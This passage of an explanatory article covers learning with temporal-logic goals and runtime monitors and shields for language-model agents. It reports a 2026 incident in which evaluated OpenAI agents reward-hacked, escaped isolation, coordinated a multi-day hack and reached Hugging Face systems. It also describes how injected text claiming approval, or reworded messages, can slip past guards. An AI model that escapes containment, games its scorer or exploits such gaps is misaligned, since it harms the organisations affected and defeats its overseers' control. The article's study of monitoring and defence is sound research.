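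The proof for other formulas reuses the levers. If no fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies a formula, then some run repeats a loop forever, and the outcome could still change after any number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues place that loop at the levers. One lever eventually takes the robot to a continuation that satisfies the formula, and the other to one that violates it. Any learner that worked for the formula could therefore also solve the lever problem.

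A deadline makes the problem learnable because an event too rare to show up in the data is also unlikely to happen before the deadline. Suppose the robot only has to avoid q for 1,000 steps. If p is one in a million, always pulling the wrong lever leads to q with probability about 0.001, so even the wrong guess is nearly optimal. With a deadline of a million steps, the same mistake leads to q about 63% of the time, and the robot needs correspondingly more data. For a machine with a known service life, a deadline may be the most practical answer, provided the designer can run many more training steps than the machine will take in use.

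Discounting has a similar effect, because the learner can ignore accidents that come late enough and still count as nearly optimal.

The theorem is about the worst environment. If p is 0.1, a few dozen pulls will usually identify the correct lever. In experiments on the lever problem with the goal "eventually reach h", Yang and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and tested several algorithms, including the one by Hahn and colleagues. They measured how many samples each algorithm needed for a 90% chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. The number rose steeply as p fell. Every curve they plot eventually reaches success, but someone who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies.

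### Why discounted rewards can't replace the formula

Alur and colleagues show that even "eventually reach the goal" cannot be translated into a discounted reward that works for all transition probabilities if the translation leaves the MDP unchanged. This holds even if the reward may depend on the history. Suppose the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and γ is 0.99. A route that always reaches the goal but takes 1,000 steps on average is worth about 0.09, while a route that has a 50% chance of reaching it in one step, and otherwise never does, is worth about 0.5. A γ above about 0.999 would reverse the order, but a sure route that takes a million steps on average would then still be worth less than the risky one.

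The translation can also change the MDP, as the scheme of Hahn and colleagues does by adding a random ending. A useful translation should also be robust, meaning that any policy with nearly the best reward satisfies the formula with nearly the highest probability. Without robustness, a learner that stops slightly short of the optimum may have learned nothing useful about the formula.

The following example, similar to theirs, shows why this is impossible. A robot can stand on a ledge or jump to another one. In the first environment, standing never causes a fall and jumping always does. In the second, standing carries a chance δ of falling at each step, and a jump succeeds with probability δ. The probabilities differ only by δ. But in the second environment, a robot that stands forever eventually falls, so the best policy is to jump at once. That policy always fails in the first environment.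 Discounted rewards change only slightly when the probabilities do, so for a small enough δ, the best policy in the second environment would earn nearly the best reward in the first, although it never satisfies the formula there.

Alur and colleagues conclude that no robust translation of this kind exists for safety requirements. Their proof assumes that the translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities and that each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the original. They leave open whether a translation could succeed if one new step could use an unlimited number of original steps. In a separate proof, they show that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements as a class.

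*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, shows another limit, which applies even when the probabilities are known. Some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action, or on a single transition. A task can be stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite runs, and the limit applies to some tasks of each kind. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a simple case in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. A designer may prefer one of them, but both always earn the same reward.

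One case that matters more in practice is a robot that alternates between two doorways and must always keep to the same side, left at both or right at both. The value of a policy is then the value of its choice at the first doorway plus the value of its choice at the second. So "left, left" and "right, right" together are worth as much as "left, right" and "right, left" together, and no reward can make both consistent policies better than both inconsistent ones. One bit of memory solves this, because the reward can then depend on which side the robot took last time. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms, for finite environments that the designer knows, that determine whether a Markov reward for a task exists and construct it if so.

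### A time limit for learning

Each of the following replies to these results adds an assumption or gives a weaker guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes that the designer knows how soon a run settles into its long-term behaviour, as measured by the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group again and again. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a group twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

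Their algorithm works on the product of the MDP and the automaton:

1. Treat every action that the agent has tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led to certain success. For the others, use the observed frequencies.
2. Compute the best policy for this optimistic model and follow it for T steps from the start.
3. Update the model and repeat, until the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tested action within T steps.

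Step 1 steers the agent towards actions it knows little about. Perez and colleagues prove that the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in the parameters, if T is counted as one of them.

For the levers, T is about 3 million steps when p is one in a million and ε is 0.05. Giving the learner T therefore means telling it roughly how rare the informative event is. A designer who knows only the smallest nonzero transition probability can calculate an upper bound on T, but the bound is extremely loose, at about 2 · 10^19 steps for the three lever states.

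The required k can also be very large. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two squares and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. The run took about 40 minutes in simulation. Perez and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary. A second experiment, on a chain of eight states, supports this, because a much smaller k was usually enough.

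### Average reward

Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run instead of a discounted total. A slow start then doesn't lower the average. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that such a translation to average reward exists for every ω-regular requirement, provided the reward can use a finite memory. This answers a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

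The paper's example of why rewards need memory is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single visit doesn't change the average. A reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards, can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

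The paper's reward machine rewards the patrol robot only while it follows one fixed action in each state, chosen so that the robot keeps returning to g and never enters q. Rewarding the robot with 1 per step for being in a region from which it can keep returning to g isn't enough, because it could stay there and never go to g. The full construction doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, or even on knowing which transitions are possible.

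The paper also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. But it converges only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes, and Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out any general bound. After 100,000 uneventful pulls of the levers, the learner's policy could still be wrong, and its data don't show how much longer it needs to run.

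In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) use average reward for an agent that learns over one uninterrupted lifetime, with no resets. They mainly assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, though they also cover a slightly weaker version. The main assumption means that no mistake is permanent, so it excludes the lever example, in which the robot can never leave h or q.

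They also restrict the requirements to "absolute liveness" properties, which no finite beginning can violate. "Visit g again and again" is one such property. "Never reach q" is not, and the closest allowed requirement for the patrol robot is "from some point on, avoid q forever and keep visiting g". A robot could enter q a thousand times and still satisfy this with probability 1, which may be acceptable if q is a muddy patch but not if it is a collision. For absolute liveness properties, the agent is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, and it can also maximise a second average reward among the policies that satisfy the formula best.

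### Enforcing the formula at run time

A designer can also leave the learned policy as it is and use a shield to enforce the formula while the robot runs. Most shields enforce only safety, but *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields for all ω-regular requirements. These shields use strategy templates, which compactly describe infinitely many successful strategies and show where the robot has to make progress.

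Learned policies often choose among actions at random. The shield shifts these probabilities towards actions that lead to g, and an adjustable parameter sets how strongly. Suppose the shield makes the robot set off for g with probability at least 0.01 each time it has the choice. If it has the choice infinitely often, it will set off infinitely often with probability 1, but it may take 100 opportunities on average to do so each time. An operator can raise the parameter when a visit is urgent, such as when the robot has to reach a charging station. If the robot can move between all the states from which it can satisfy the formula, Anand and colleagues prove that a low enough setting keeps the average reward as close as desired to that of the best unshielded policy.

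The shield is built from a graph of which transitions are possible, and does not require their probabilities. A designer who knows that lever 2 can lead to q, even with a probability of one in a billion, can block that lever before the robot pulls anything. If the graph wrongly omits that transition, the shield allows the robot to pull lever 2.

### When the maximum isn't enough

Even a perfect learner only finds the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, which may be too low. For the grid robot and the formula "(not *hazard*) U *depot*", that probability is 0.1, so a learner that maximises it will converge to a policy that fails nine times out of ten. Nobody will notice this unless someone compares the result with a threshold.

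Maximising the probability of safety can also make a policy safer than it needs to be. The delivery robot maximises its probability of "never collide" by taking the ring road, although the coin toss meets the 10% limit at a lower cost.

With a single formula, it can also be unclear which part of the requirement fails. Suppose one patrol policy enters q with probability 0.10 and otherwise satisfies the whole formula, while another never enters q but gets stuck in a harmless corner with probability 0.15. A learner that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula picks the first policy, 0.90 against 0.85, even though only that policy enters q. Giving "never reach q" its own threshold would prevent this, as in the multi-objective model checking of Etessami and colleagues.

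Checking a threshold after training is simpler than finding the best policy, but it also requires a bound on T. Perez and colleagues describe a test that runs a fixed policy many times for T steps and counts the runs whose long-term behaviour satisfies the formula. Estimating the probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. For the levers, with p at one in a million, each run may need 4.6 million steps, for a total of up to 85 billion. If each run lasted 1,000 steps, the robot would still be at the levers at the end of about 999 runs in 1,000, whichever lever it was pulling.

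## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, for example by running code or sending an email. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for that investigation.

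OpenAI names reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in an unintended way, as a primary cause of the intrusion. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. But the intrusion didn't improve their scores, because they were trying to pass a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't contain. The delivery robot's route through the yard, by contrast, did have the lowest cost. The incident suggests that training on scores can encourage unsafe behaviour, but not that the behaviour was optimal for the score. OpenAI lists other causes, including the agents' persistence on tasks that may have had no solution.

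### One approval rule

Suppose a company requires that no message leave its system before a manager approves. With *send* for an outgoing message and *approve* for the manager's approval, the rule in LTL is

((not *send*) U *approve*) or (G not *send*).

The second half is needed because "until" requires the approval to come eventually. Without the second half, an agent that never sends anything and never gets approval would break the rule.

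A monitor that blocks forbidden calls needs only two states:

```
              approve
   LOCKED ---------------> OPEN
   block send              allow every call
   allow other calls       stay in OPEN
```

Here it is on a short run. The manager works inside the system, so asking for approval doesn't count as *send*.

| Step | Call or event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
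| 1 | read the sales file | locked | allow | locked |
| 2 | email a summary to a client | locked | block | locked |
| 3 | ask the manager for approval | locked | allow | locked |
| 4 | manager approves | locked | – | open |
| 5 | email the summary to the client | open | allow | open |
| 6 | email the whole sales file to a stranger | open | allow | open |

Step 6 obeys the rule as written, since an approval has already happened. Resetting the monitor to "locked" after every message would block step 6, but the agent could still use the approval for the summary to send the sales file instead. The approval has to name a particular message, which requires a separate two-state monitor for each message. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes metric first-order temporal logic for such rules, because it can refer to data such as individual messages, and an existing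 program, MonPoly, can monitor rules written in it.

The monitor does not need to model the language model or the outside world. A cruise control needs a model of its surroundings because a move that looks harmless now can make a later crash unavoidable, whereas an agent can always refrain from sending. The guarantee assumes that only the manager can trigger *approve* and that *send* covers every way out of the system. In July the agents found ways around their isolation, and a monitor on the email tool cannot block traffic that bypasses that tool.

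### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer (the trigger), the system tests whether the recipient is outside the family (the check) and, if so, asks the user to confirm (the response). Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The checks are ordinary program functions that can use the record of the run so far, so the language could express the approval rule.

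On household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, the rules reduced the rate of completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories. Without them, the rate reached 79% in one category. Completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, though waiting for a user's answer takes much longer.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of risky cases for agents that write code. In their results, the agent tried to run code after a risky instruction 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The figure is 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent ran code but didn't do what the instruction asked. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. They wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, which makes the test easier than deployment.

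Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model caught 87% of risky code in cases the model hadn't seen as examples. Some rules recognised only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. Another rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering a plant. In eight driving scenarios, handwritten rules prevented every traffic violation, but o1's rules prevented only five.

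### Rules translated from policy documents

Translating a company's policies into formal rules by hand is slow, since they may fill a handbook. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and write them in LTL. Before each action, the system retrieves the relevant rules, uses search tools and language models to decide whether each term in them is true, and checks the rules formally.

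Each rule has a learned weight, so the system can allow an action that breaks a rule. It gives an outcome more probability the more weight its satisfied rules have, and allows an action if acting is more probable than not acting by a required margin. Suppose sending a message breaks the approval rule, with weight 1, but satisfies a rule about answering clients, with weight 1.5. The probabilities of sending and not sending are proportional to e^1.5 and e^1, so they are 0.62 and 0.38. If the required margin is zero, the agent may send the message without approval. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing every rule absolutely can cause many false alarms.

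The system was tested on recorded runs of web agents, including about 3,100 unsafe runs produced by attacking an agent. It classified about 91% of runs correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs, and identified 90% of the violated rules. GPT-4o alone, given the policy, was about 75% accurate. The full system took 31 to 34 seconds per run, compared with 6 to 7 for GPT-4o alone.

In live use, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab, and from 47% to 65% on shopping sites. The agent still broke a policy in nearly half of its successful GitLab tasks. These percentages exclude failed tasks, so they don't show how many tasks the agent failed because of the guard.

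### A proof about the guard's code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a guard as a Python function, together with conditions its output must satisfy. A program verifier, Nagini, then tries to prove that the function always satisfies them. For the approval rule, the function could take two inputs, whether the action is an outgoing message and whether the manager has approved it. The condition would be that the function returns "deny" whenever the action is an outgoing message the manager has not approved.

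Nagini can prove this for every combination of inputs, but at run time another language model fills in those inputs from the agent's data. If a web page contains the words "the manager has approved this message" and the model treats them as true, the verified function correctly returns "allow" for the input it received. The proof also doesn't establish that the conditions express what the user wanted. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check this.

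VeriGuard's main test uses attacks on agents in ten settings, such as instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. The table compares VeriGuard with a plain guard, a language model that judges each action directly.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed without a guard | Tasks completed, no attack | Under attack, no guard | Under attack, plain guard | Under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
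| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Both guards reduced successful attacks to zero with all four models, so that result can't be due to the proof. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. VeriGuard's measured advantage is that its agents complete more tasks, but much of this depends on how it intervenes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed no tasks when VeriGuard ended the whole task after a violation, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded when it only warned the agent. The results in the table come from both warning the agent and blocking the suspicious tool call.

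### Predicting a violation

These guards judge the action an agent is about to take. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, is designed to intervene earlier. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often recorded runs move from one combination of true and false values to another. These counts define a Markov chain, from which a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe. The system intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ.

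Suppose an agent has an unapproved draft. In 30 recorded runs, it asked for approval 24 times and sent the draft 6 times. The method adds 1 to each count so that possible but unobserved moves don't get probability zero. The estimated probability of a violation is then 7/32, or about 0.22. If asking for approval always leads to a safe ending, the probability of staying safe is about 0.78, so the system intervenes at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.7.

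The researchers tested the method on a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At its strictest, the monitor prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings let the agent complete far more tasks, but it could ignore the warnings. When the system computed the probabilities in advance, the delay was under 50 milliseconds per decision.

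The experiments in *ProbGuard* used only 30 runs per task. In the approval example, the 95% Hoeffding interval for the violation rate would extend from 0 to about 0.45. Certifying the learned chains to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the type of guarantee. *ProbGuard* states that its aim was to give useful warnings, not certification.

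The method was also tested on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms in six safe scenarios. Some warnings came more than 12 seconds before a violation, but one came only 0.01 seconds before. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate rose to 75%.

### Newer systems and independent tests

All these results come from the systems' own developers, who used different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* compares monitors more neutrally by replaying recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, so that monitors with different rules all receive the same behaviour. However, a recorded agent can't change course after a block, so replay can't measure how many tasks would succeed or fail because of a monitor. The paper concludes that history-based rules need both trustworthy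 records of where data came from and benchmarks that log the necessary events.

*AgentLTL* (2026) argues that recent guards that intercept tool calls have limited ability to reason about several steps at once. In its example, an agent gives the same answer whether or not it looks up evidence. A temporal rule on the sequence of calls can distinguish the two runs, which is impossible from the answer alone.

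*MENTOR* (2026) is closer to the shields for robots. It combines LTL rules about the order of tool calls with constraints on their arguments, then computes which calls are unsafe and which make progress at each point. When it blocks a call, it returns instructions on what to do first or how to repair the arguments. One version also prevents the language model from generating the text of an unsafe call. But the system uses a language model to label the task and some tool outputs, so its rules are only as reliable as those labels.

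### What a robot's designer has

The designers of the grid robot, the cruise control and the aircraft system could describe how an action changes the world. Few such descriptions exist for email, websites and people. The approval rule works without one, but if the company also requires a reply to every complaint within a day, the agent can't satisfy both rules if the only manager goes on holiday. It would have to ask for approval early, and a shield could enforce that only with a model of when managers respond. Records can supply estimates for the model, but *ProbGuard* acknowledges that its statistical guarantees don't cover a model that omits relevant history. An attacker can also create situations that rarely appear in the records.

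The second difficulty is the number of possible states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word messages, about as many as there are states in the classic Pac-Man maze. Jansen and colleagues could reduce the number of states by ignoring the dots, which didn't affect capture. Words in a message can't be ignored in the same way, because changing one can turn a harmless summary into a leak. Replacing the text with a handful of true-or-false statements makes the calculation feasible, but 20 statements already give more than a million combinations, and someone has to choose statements that capture the danger.

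Deciding whether a statement is true can be harder still. An aircraft's instruments measure its distance from an intruder, with some error, but no instrument measures whether a message is confidential. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of confidential messages. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can raise that chance by rewording messages until one passes. The company could instead require the manager to approve every outgoing message, but the manager would receive many more requests and may start approving them without reading.

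### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under the model. For the grid robot, the world model is the table of moves, the specification is the limit of 0.2 on the risk of entering the hazard, and the verifier is the iteration that computes the lowest risk. The aim is to get the same kind of guarantee for far more capable systems in far less orderly surroundings.

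One objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. The approval monitor avoids this problem by restricting a single channel, but a guarantee that an agent's emails cause no harm would need a model of how people react to them. Another objection is that "harm" is at least as hard to specify and detect as "confidential". Under the framework, a guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. As with the robust shields, though, the bound doesn't cover dangers that the model leaves out.

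*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) argues that controller synthesis is impractical in open-ended settings because it requires explicit, finite models and searches them exhaustively. The paper proposes that agents build and check such models as they go. A language model would write a small model of an unfamiliar situation in a model checker's input language. The checker would look for errors, and the language model would revise its draft. The agent would then act, collect new data and repeat the process.

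This is an untested research agenda. Delgrange gives an example of what could go wrong. A warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A model checker given that world model would also certify the shortcut as safe. The verifier therefore also has to track where the world model is based on enough data, and treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data on it.
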